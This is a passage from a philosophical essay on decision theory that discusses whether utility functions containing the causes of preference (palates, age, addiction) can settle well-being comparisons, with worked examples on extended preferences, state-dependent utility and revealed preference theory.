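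| Age | U, comfortable life | U, exciting life | V, comfortable life | V, exciting life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 9 |
| 80 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Both functions rank the exciting life higher at 20 and the comfortable life higher at 80. Between those ages, the value of the comfortable life rises from 1.2 to 1.8 on U and falls from 6 to 2.25 on V. If the rise on U showed that she likes getting older, the fall on V would show that she doesn't, so neither function represents her preferences about age.

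Broome's rule for when two such functions represent the same preferences with the same causes, where φ stands for all the causes, is:

V(x; φ) = f(U(x; φ), φ), where f is increasing in its first argument

For each value of φ, we can change the utilities in any way that keeps the objects in the same order, and the change can differ between values of φ. Utilities for different values of φ are therefore not comparable. If age were an object too, she would rank combinations of a life and an age, and any change would have to keep all those combinations in the same order. Multiplying by 100/t would then generally not be allowed.

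Nobody would make this mistake about age, as Broome says, but he found it in published work on addiction. The economist Menahem Yaari, writing in 1978, modelled a drinker whose past consumption of whisky makes her value whisky more. In Broome's simplified version, w₁ is the whisky she drank earlier, and w₂ and b₂ are the whisky and bread she has now. Her preferences between whisky and bread can be represented by either of these:

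w₁ × w₂ + b₂

w₂ + b₂/w₁

Suppose she now has 2 units of whisky and 6 of bread. If she drank 1 unit earlier, both formulas give 8. If she drank 3 units, the upper formula gives 12 and the lower one gives 4. Yaari assumed that a person is better off if her utility rises at one time and stays the same at every other time. On that assumption, her earlier drinking did her good according to the upper formula and harm according to the lower one. But she may have no preference now about how much she used to drink. Yaari avoided the error in a later paper.

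### When a cause is also an object

Broome doesn't deny that people can have preferences about the causes of their preferences. The same thing can be both a cause and an object of preference, but these are different roles, just as a town councillor may also distribute charity without that being part of a councillor's job.

Comfort could be both a cause of preference and something preferred if it were addictive. Let h be the comfort a person actually has, and put h in place of t in U and V. When h is 60, she prefers a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement to one with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. When h is 40, her preference reverses. In each case she prefers the life with the comfort level she already has, which raises the question of which life is better for her overall.

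We can't find out how well off she is by assuming that the comfort she has is always the comfort she is considering, which makes h equal to c and removes h from the formula. U then gives both lives about 1.71, so they seem equally good, but V gives about 2.85 to the comfortable life and 4.27 to the exciting one, even though U and V originally represented the same preferences. Broome argues that a function containing a cause represents many rankings, one for each value of the cause, and that combining the symbols can't produce an overall ranking that didn't already exist.

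### If tastes were among the goods

Broome mainly criticizes an argument about comparing one person's well-being with another's. Suppose Ana prefers chocolate and Carl prefers vanilla. We can't tell from their preferences whether Ana with chocolate is better off than Carl with vanilla, which is a problem for anyone who thinks preferences are our only evidence about well-being. Some economists therefore turned to extended preferences, which are preferences between combinations of circumstances and personal characteristics. For example, Ana might compare eating chocolate as herself with eating vanilla as someone who has all of Carl's traits.

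If everyone had the same extended preferences, that shared ranking could settle who was better off. Serge-Christophe Kolm, John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow all suggested that everyone must, provided that the combinations include enough. Arrow proposed counting as goods both the wine and "the ability to enjoy and discriminate". Kolm proposed that whenever two people's preferences differ, we find what makes them differ and move it into the object of preference. In outline, the argument is:

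1. People's preferences have causes, and anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences.
2. A single function, with a full list of those causes in it, therefore describes everybody's preferences.
3. People can have preferences about the causes too, if we ask them to compare complete combinations of circumstances, tastes and upbringing.

Therefore, everyone ranks the complete combinations in the same way.

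Broome accepts the premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. The function in premise 2 is the same for everyone only because it contains a different ranking for each set of causes. Listing the causes again among the objects doesn't stop them from being causes. He would rather live as an academic, with an academic's characteristics, than as a financial adviser, with a financial adviser's characteristics, because an academic has a slight chance of adding to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't value knowledge in the same way if he were a financial adviser, but he ranks the two lives as he does because he values it now. He expects a financial adviser to rank them the other way round. Broome calls it a "fantasy" to think he could escape the influence of his own values by contemplating them.

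The same thing can happen with dessert. Suppose the chocolatier who would refuse the taste pill and a pastry cook who has devoted his career to vanilla each consider two packages. One is chocolate with the chocolatier's tastes and training, and the other is vanilla with the pastry cook's. Even if both packages contain equal enjoyment, each person may prefer their own without misunderstanding what the other would be like.

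Broome finds a different argument mixed in with this one. If Ana had all of Carl's characteristics, none of her own personality would be left, so his evening would be exactly as good for her as it is for him, and the same goes for anyone else. Broome agrees so far. The next step is that people prefer whatever would be better for them, so they must all rank Carl's evening in the same place. Broome rejects that step because Ana's preference can't *make* Carl's evening better than hers, and two well-informed, rational people can still weigh the goods in a life differently. He suspects that these economists assume a life is good only to the extent it contains one thing, such as happiness. That assumption is far more plausible for a dessert than for a career, which may be why it seems natural to expect agreement about the taste pill.

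### Replies about extended preferences

Harsanyi takes a more moderate position in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He advises people comparing two extended alternatives to set aside their own attitudes as far as they can, as a historian with strong political views tries to be fair to past ages. He admits that nobody can do this completely and that people may reach somewhat different conclusions, but he thinks the conclusions will usually be close. This gives up the claim that everyone's extended preferences must be identical. It also changes the question, since a preference Ana forms by setting aside her own attitudes may not be the preference she has.

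Other philosophers have doubted whether extended preferences make sense. Ana can't be Carl, so it is unclear what she would be preferring. Matthew Adler proposes that someone who seems to prefer another person's situation really has a belief about who is better off. Alex Voorhoeve considers a person whose amnesia is so severe that she doesn't know who she is, and asks what she would rather find out.

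Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that neither manoeuvre is necessary. They start from the philosopher John Perry's story of a shopper who knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realize that it is him. He tidies up only when he comes to believe "I am making a mess", a belief about his own position in the world. Greaves and Lederman think preferences can work the same way, and they represent each option as a pair of a possible world and a person in it. Ana can then rank (this world, Ana) against (this world, Carl) without imagining the impossible situation in which she is Carl. She doesn't need amnesia either, because people often prefer what they know to be false, as when someone who is ill would rather be well.

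Greaves and Lederman defend extended preferences as real preferences, but they agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ. They identify a further kind of disagreement using Broome's later example of Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Olga might think so little of a banker's values that she would rather live as an academic even on the supposition that she had those values. Neil ranks the lives open to someone like him in the opposite order.

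Such disagreements make it hard to build a shared scale of well-being. Suppose that Ana and Carl each prefer future w to future z for themselves, but that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana in z than Carl in w, and would rather be Carl in z than Ana in w. If we respect each person's preferences about his or her own life, and also whatever everyone agrees on, then:

- Ana in w is better off than Ana in z, because she prefers w.
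- Ana in z is better off than Carl in w, because everyone agrees.
- Carl in w is better off than Carl in z, because he prefers w.
- Carl in z is better off than Ana in w, because everyone agrees.

The ranking is circular. The Principle of Acceptance could avoid this by requiring everyone to rank the possible versions of Carl's life as Carl does, but Olga violates that principle without being irrational or badly informed.

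Greaves and Lederman also consider stricter standards of rationality. If an ideally informed person must never prefer what is worse, a single dissenter makes two people's lives incomparable, and there will nearly always be one. If her preferences must match the facts about well-being exactly, everyone agrees, but those facts were supposed to come from people's preferences. They compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that a rational person believes it, when part of being rational is having true beliefs about arithmetic. They recommend that defenders of the preference theory base comparisons on something else, such as how strongly each person wants things.

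### A dessert and the palate to eat it with

Ana's case is simpler than Carl's because she is comparing two versions of herself. But her palate can be a cause of her preference, something she has a preference about, or both. Three possible utility functions all set a dessert's utility equal to her enjoyment of it while she has her present palate. After she takes the swap pill, the first still does, the second subtracts 5 from her enjoyment, and the third adds 5 to it.

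| Dessert and palate | Enjoyment | Enjoyment, less 5 after the pill | Enjoyment, plus 5 after the pill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolate, present palate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vanilla, present palate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vanilla, swapped palate | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Chocolate, swapped palate | 4 | −1 | 9 |

All three functions rank chocolate first when Ana has her present palate and vanilla first when she has the swapped one. So if p is only a cause, they represent the same preferences by Broome's rule. But if they are read as rankings of the four rows, they conflict about the pill. She should be indifferent to it under the enjoyment column, refuse it under the next, and be eager to take it under the last. Writing U(Taste(x)) amounts to choosing the enjoyment column, and what Ana eats with each palate gives no reason to choose it over the others.

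Equal enjoyment implies equal utility only if Ana ranks desserts by enjoyment. A defender of the formula could argue that the enjoyment column isn't arbitrary, because points of enjoyment measure something real and 10 points before the pill are the same amount as 10 points after it. Even if that is true, it shows only that the two evenings are equally enjoyable, and the chocolatier can agree with that and still refuse the pill.

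Her enjoyment could also cause her preference without being what she prefers, just as Moore thought pleasure could produce a desire without being what the person desires. Harsanyi describes a habitual coffee drinker whose preference comes from years of finding coffee satisfying. We can't tell from that history whether he would be just as content with an equally satisfying cup of tea.

The formula is justified if Ana also ranks pairs of food and palate. We can then write U(x, p), with a comma, and treat both as objects of preference. People evidently do rank some such pairs. An addict who tries medication or hypnosis to get rid of a craving would rather live without both the drug and the craving than go on with both. Harsanyi uses such pairs to answer the philosopher James Griffin's puzzle about a man who doesn't like caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. If a person's utility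 depends on what he would prefer with full information, it seems to follow that the man would get a lot of utility from caviar tonight, but he wouldn't. Harsanyi replies that the man's informed preference is for caviar eaten with a trained palate, and that he doesn't like caviar eaten with an untrained one.

That ranking still covers too few options to show that the man wants caviar only for the enjoyment. He would also have to compare eating caviar with a trained palate to eating something he already enjoys, such as buttered toast, with his current palate. If he is indifferent whenever the enjoyment is equal, enjoyment may be all he wants. If he would still rather be a person who appreciates caviar, he cares about the palate itself.

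Premise 2 of the chocolate argument is about such a ranking. It states that Ana, judging today, is indifferent between chocolate with her present palate and vanilla with the swapped one. If this is true, her palate is an object of her preference as well as a cause of it, and the argument doesn't make the mistake that Broome describes. But someone who defends premise 2 by pointing out that U(Taste(x)) gives both evenings the same number does make that mistake.

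The palate Ana has today also influences how she ranks the pairs, so a complete notation would include it twice:

U(x, p; q)

Here x is the dessert, p is the palate she imagines eating it with, and q is the palate she has while making the comparison. Premise 2 fixes q at her present palate and varies x and p. Judging the pill by her later preferences would mean changing q as well.

Ana's ranking of pairs can also resemble Olga's attitude to Neil's life. She might want to eat chocolate even on an evening when she would enjoy vanilla far more, just as Ben might arrange for a friend to make him eat an apple he no longer liked. The chocolate argument therefore works only if she accepts that, for each palate, the better dessert is the one she would enjoy more with that palate. She must also be indifferent between palates when the enjoyment is equal, even when she loves both desserts. If Ana wants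 chocolate for itself as long as she loves it, she can still rank pairs of food and palate, but she fails that last condition.

Some people may have no such ranking. Ana might be unable to compare the two evenings, which isn't the same as being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra cent would be enough to make her choose the vanilla, but if she can't compare the evenings, the cent might not help her decide. In that case, U(Taste(x)) would still correctly predict what she would order with either palate, but it wouldn't show whether she wanted the chocolate or the enjoyment.

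## Reading a utility function off an agent's choices

Someone who watched Ana order dessert every night for a year would learn that she prefers chocolate to vanilla, but not whether she wants chocolate for itself. Suppose chocolate itself is worth a to her, enjoying what she eats is worth b, and her mild enjoyment of vanilla counts as zero. With her present tastes, chocolate is worth a + b and vanilla 0. Her orders depend only on these totals, so an observer can't tell from them how much of chocolate's value to her comes from the food and how much from the enjoyment.

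Prices don't help. Suppose Ana will pay up to $4 more for chocolate than for vanilla, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. Then a + b is 4, which is compatible with very different wants:

| What she wants | a | b | Chocolate | Vanilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the chocolate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Some of each | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the enjoyment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Gambles between the desserts don't distinguish these cases either, since in every row she would pay up to $2 for an even chance of chocolate instead of vanilla. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that household production functions, of the kind Stigler and Becker use, are very difficult to determine, and this is one reason why.

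If Ana stopped enjoying chocolate, any desire she had for chocolate itself might fade too, so her new orders wouldn't show whether she had wanted it for its own sake or only for the enjoyment.

Comparing chocolate with a lemon tart that Ana enjoys equally would be more informative. But a record of her orders doesn't show how much she enjoys each one, and the observer can't infer equal enjoyment from equal willingness to pay without assuming that enjoyment is all she pays for.

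### Two gambles over food and taste

Ana's preferences over pairs of food and taste contain the missing information. The following procedure is only an illustration, because it requires a pill that, as before, swaps how much she enjoys the two desserts. Let c be the utility she loses by having her taste altered, apart from any effect on her enjoyment, and assume that a, b and c combine additively.

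| Dessert and taste | Utility | With a = 1, b = 3, c = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolate, present taste | a + b | 4 |
| Vanilla, altered taste | b − c | 2.6 |
| Chocolate, altered taste | a − c | 0.6 |
| Vanilla, present taste | 0 | 0 |

The observer doesn't know these numbers, but can offer Ana a choice. She can have vanilla with the altered taste for certain, or a gamble that gives her chocolate with her present taste with probability p, and otherwise vanilla with her present taste. If p is close to 1, she takes the gamble, and if it is close to 0, she takes the certain dessert. The observer adjusts p until she is indifferent, and then does the same for chocolate with the altered taste, calling that probability q. At the points of indifference:

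p × (a + b) = b − c

q × (a + b) = a − c

For this Ana, p is 2.6/4 = 0.65 and q is 0.6/4 = 0.15.

The observer now works backwards from 0.65 and 0.15. Utilities have no fixed unit, so the observer can choose one that makes a + b equal to 1. Then b − c = 0.65 and a − c = 0.15. Subtracting one from the other gives b − a = 0.5, and since a and b add up to 1, b is 0.75 and a is 0.25. That leaves c = 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. In general:

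a = (1 − p + q)/2

b = (1 + p − q)/2

c = (1 − p − q)/2

These weights are the original 1, 3 and 0.4 divided by 4. We could convert them into dollars using the $4 Ana would pay for chocolate over vanilla. Chocolate itself would then be worth $1 to her, the enjoyment would be worth $3, and she would want 40 cents to put up with the change of taste.

Someone who wanted only enjoyment, and didn't mind the pill, would give p = 1 and q = 0, while someone who wanted only chocolate would give p = 0 and q = 1. Premise 2 of the chocolate argument, that Ana is content with the swap, requires p = 1, so it is false if her answer is 0.65.

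The observer can't tell from her answer about vanilla alone why she isn't content. If her other answer had been 0.35 instead of 0.15, the weights would have been a = 0.35, b = 0.65 and c = 0, and she would have objected to the swap only because she would miss the chocolate. A third person could also answer 0.65 for the vanilla but care nothing for chocolate itself, with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.35. She would object only to having her taste altered. Chocolate with the altered taste would be worth −0.35 to her, less than dull vanilla without the pill, so the observer would have to use it as the bad result of the gambles.

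### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The formulas turn any two answers into three weights, whether or not the weights really add. Consider again the version of Ana who wants chocolate for itself only while she loves it. She gets 10 points from a dessert she enjoys, loses 2 if she loves chocolate and goes without it, and doesn't mind the pill at all. If mild enjoyment again counts as zero, her utilities are:

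| Dessert and taste | Utility | Equivalent chance of the best pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolate, present taste | 10 | 1 |
| Vanilla, altered taste | 10 | 1 |
| Chocolate, altered taste | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vanilla, present taste | −2 | 0 |

With p = 1 and q = 1/6, the formulas give a = 1/12, b = 11/12 and c = −1/12. She is indifferent to having her taste altered, but the negative cost makes it look as if she would like it. The pill also ends a want that vanilla would have left unsatisfied, and the formulas include this side effect in c because they have no separate term for it.

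One can check for the problem with a pill that makes Ana love both desserts. If the weights add, chocolate should be worth more than vanilla by exactly *a* after this pill, whatever she thinks of taking it. For the Ana with weights of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.10, the difference should be 0.25. The Ana with the conditional want would rate chocolate at 10 and vanilla at 8, a difference of 2 points on a 12-point scale (−2 to 10), or 1/6. The formulas gave *a* = 1/12, so her answers would fail the check.

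Even when the weights do add, c combines a dislike of interference and an attachment to one's own tastes. Some people would hate to let a drug change them, but wouldn't mind if the same change came with age. The chocolatier would mind it either way. The observer could separate the two by asking about a taste that changes by itself overnight. If Ana's answer for vanilla rose from 0.65 to 0.71, then 0.04 of the original 0.10 would be attachment to her tastes and 0.06 would be dislike of the pill.

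Small errors in Ana's answers also matter. If she said 0.75 for the vanilla when 0.65 was correct, the estimate of c would drop by half, to 0.05. People probably can't give such answers about an imaginary pill to within a few hundredths. The procedure might still distinguish someone who cares mainly about enjoyment from someone who cares mainly about chocolate.

We cannot tell from Ana's answers about gambles, however precise, whether eating chocolate causes her enjoyment or is an instance of it (a realizer preference). Both possibilities give a = 0 and b = 1 and lead to the same answers about every gamble.

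### When utility depends on the state

Economists and statisticians have struggled with a similar problem about beliefs. Suppose Ana can choose between two identical boxes of chocolates, one that will arrive tomorrow only if she has a cold and one that will arrive only if she is well. She picks the second. She may think she probably won't have a cold, or she may think a cold is quite likely but that chocolates would be wasted on her if she had one.

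Her utility for chocolate here is state-dependent, meaning that it depends on which possible state of the world is the real one. Only the product of probability and utility affects her choices, so an observer can double one state's probability relative to the other's, halve the utility of chocolate in that state, and still predict everything she does.

Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) explores the problem through a story well known to decision theorists. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets on the outcome. His bets would be a good guide if money would mean as much to him whether she lived or died, but her death would change his life and could change what money is worth to him. In each of Baccelli's versions, x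 dollars are worth x to Mr. Smith if she lives, and the versions differ only in what the money is worth to him if she dies.

| If his wife dies, Mr. Smith | Utility of $x if she dies | Chance of success, in his opinion | What his bets suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| becomes more cautious | √x | 1/2 | success is likelier when the prize is $100, failure when it is 25 cents |
| gives up worldly things | −x | 2/3 | failure is less likely than something impossible |
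| no longer cares about anything | always the same | 1/2 | failure is impossible |
| enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | success is twice as likely as failure |

In the bottom row, for example, a bet that pays $100 if the operation succeeds is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and one that pays $100 if it fails is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. A man who valued money equally in both cases, and thought the chance of success was two thirds, would bet the same way. If Mrs. Smith judged by his bets, she would think her husband more optimistic than he is.

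The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, a single utility function and a single set of probabilities can represent them. The cautious husband and the ascetic each violate one of the conditions, so the theorist can tell that something is wrong. The other two husbands meet all the conditions, but Savage's method gives an exact probability that is wrong. The probabilities are unique only if one assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state, and the bets can't establish that.

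Some decision theorists settle for the product of probability and utility because it is enough to predict much of what people do. Someone who runs a café can also manage with just a + b. But this means giving up on learning what Mr. Smith believes or what Ana wants chocolate for.

Savage's answer was to describe the outcomes more fully, as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that Savage's method then requires Mr. Smith to have preferences about impossible options, such as one that gives him $50 and a successful operation in every state, including the one in which the operation fails.

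The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler use the fuller descriptions differently. They ask the agent to compare imaginary lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, with all the probabilities stated. Mr. Smith can therefore answer without relying on his own opinion of the operation's chances, and his answers show how much money is worth to him in each state. Suppose money is worth half as much to him if his wife dies, and he pays twice as much for a bet on success as for one on failure. After adjusting for the difference in the value of money, the theorist correctly infers that he considers success and failure equally likely.

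This method can't recover the beliefs of the husband who would value no prize if his wife died. But it can show that his indifference comes from his utilities rather than from a belief that she is certain to live.

Baccelli points out that many of these comparisons are not choices anyone could face. Mr. Smith may well prefer "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed", but he can't choose between them, because that would require his wife's survival and her death both to be certain. Baccelli concludes that preferences must extend beyond choices if they are to reveal beliefs in cases like this.

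Ana's case is easier than Mr. Smith's. He can't influence the operation, but a taste pill would let her choose her taste. Someone could then serve her each of her four pairs, with a guest to make sure she ate the dessert she had agreed to eat. Her choices are hypothetical for now, but would become real if someone invented the pill. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, reports a common view that the problem can be solved only when the person can influence which state occurs, but argues against it.

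Bets are harder to interpret when the person betting can influence the outcome. In an example from the economist Jacques Drèze, an archer who will win $100 if he misses a target can miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how good a shot he thinks he is. Similarly, if someone offered Ana $100 to have gone off chocolate by Friday, she might accept because she planned to eat a hundred pieces on Thursday. The observer avoids this problem by fixing her taste in each pair instead of asking her to bet on it.

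### Whether hypothetical choices are evidence

The weights a, b and c come from what Ana says she would choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Revealed preference theory grew out of this idea. In a strict form of the theory, a person prefers one thing to another only if she chooses it when both are available. On that view, Ana has no preference about the taste pill, since nobody has offered her one, and there is no fact about how the value of chocolate divides into a and b.

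According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson, and he may have changed his mind. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) still finds the theory powerful in economics and notes that several philosophers have recently defended it.

Its opponents hold that preferences are mental states that help cause choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which scientists can't observe directly but have good reason to think are real. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes something close to this as the majority view among philosophical decision theorists, though she rejects it herself. If preferences are mental states, Ana's answers about the pill are evidence of preferences she had before anyone asked, though the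 evidence is fallible because she may misjudge how she would feel.

Hausman (2023) defends a version of the mental-state view in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*. He thinks a preference in economics ranks alternatives as the person understands them and takes account of everything she considers relevant, though the ranking can be careless or ill-informed. A ranking of desserts by enjoyment reflects only one factor, so it matches her preferences only if nothing else matters to her, which is what a = 0 and c = 0 mean in Ana's case.

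Hausman argues that one can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what people believe. He borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli even though their preferences are opposite. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) replies that the theory can take account of beliefs in describing the options. Tony chose Bella Napoli from the restaurants he thought were open, and Vesuvio wasn't among them, so his choice doesn't show that he likes Vesuvio less. This seems a fair answer to the example, but it means, as Hausman says, that an observer can no longer tell what Tony's options were just by watching him.

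Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. Voters prefer one candidate's victory to another's, but each voter chooses only how to vote. A chess player likewise prefers some of her opponent's possible moves to others. And if preferences were only choices, saying that someone chose chocolate because she preferred it would explain nothing.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that last complaint by questioning what counts as an explanation. She argues that an account of someone's preferences can explain their choices by unifying them, without identifying what caused those choices. If Ana orders chocolate cake, chocolate ice cream and hot chocolate, one ranking covers all three orders. The reply works reasonably well for desserts Ana has actually ordered, but the account that she wants chocolate and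 the account that she wants enjoyment unify those orders equally well.

Thoma can use the pill in her theory because she holds that someone prefers one option to another if she does *or would* choose it, so what Ana would choose among the four pairs counts. Hausman objects that this lets mental states back in. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, but he may still prefer one. If he would choose the toast, he now has a disposition to choose it when he believes both are available, and he thinks such a disposition is a preference in the mental sense.

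This part of the dispute makes little difference in Ana's case. If she would be indifferent between vanilla with the altered taste and a 0.65 chance of the best pair, Thoma and Hausman can both use that fact, although they disagree about what makes it a preference. Only the strict version of revealed preference theory excludes it, and that version would also exclude most people's preferences about elections. It seems more reasonable to accept hypothetical choices as evidence and worry about how accurately people predict them.

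### How finely to describe an outcome

Thoma and Hausman also disagree about how much detail the objects of preference contain. In one of Thoma's examples, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she prefers its taste to that of tea. The next morning she drinks tea, because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her preference has reversed if the options are just coffee and tea, but not if they are "coffee on an ordinary day", "coffee before a meeting" and so on.

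Decision theorists usually assume that a preference doesn't change with the context, so they need the more detailed descriptions. Thoma argues that ordinary preferences are much less detailed, and that the preferences in decision theory therefore can't be ordinary mental states. Hausman replies that actual choices aren't that detailed either. The woman might, for example, surprise an observer by drinking tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat. He regards complete descriptions as an idealization, and thinks a theorist can add whatever details matter to the choice.

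The amount of detail in the list of outcomes also affects which wants look terminal. In Savage's system, as in Yudkowsky's, only outcomes have utilities of their own. If the list contains "chocolate" and "vanilla", chocolate's utility doesn't derive from anything else, so Ana seems to want chocolate for its own sake. Now suppose the list distinguishes chocolate she enjoys from chocolate she doesn't. If only enjoyment matters to her, chocolate makes no difference to an outcome's utility once her enjoyment is fixed, even though Ana herself hasn't changed. Similarly, if the list stopped at "has the car keys", the keys would look terminal too.

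In Richard Jeffrey's system, even the proposition "Ana has her car keys" has a utility, which may be high on a day when she needs the car to get chocolate. Because that utility is an average over possible worlds, it doesn't show by itself whether she wants the keys as a means. To find out, one has to compare worlds that differ in whether she has the keys and in nothing else she might care about.

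Coarse descriptions can also make utility seem to depend on the state. Ana's utility for "a box of chocolates" falls when she has a cold, but her utility for "a box of chocolates she can taste" may not. Savage's remedy works well in her case but leads to impossible options in Mr. Smith's.

But we can always describe outcomes in more detail, and too much detail makes a theory of preference empty. The stamp collector was irrational because her preferences ran in a circle. If we count stamp A as one outcome when the alternative is B and as a different outcome when the alternative is C, her preferences are no longer circular, even though she has still lost thirty cents.

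A sensible rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if the person would prefer one to the other when everything else she cares about is the same. By that rule, the chocolatier's outcomes have to specify both the flavour and the palate she tastes it with. If someone answered p = 1 and q = 0, and her weights passed the check with the pill that makes her love both desserts, her outcomes need to specify only how much she enjoys what she eats.
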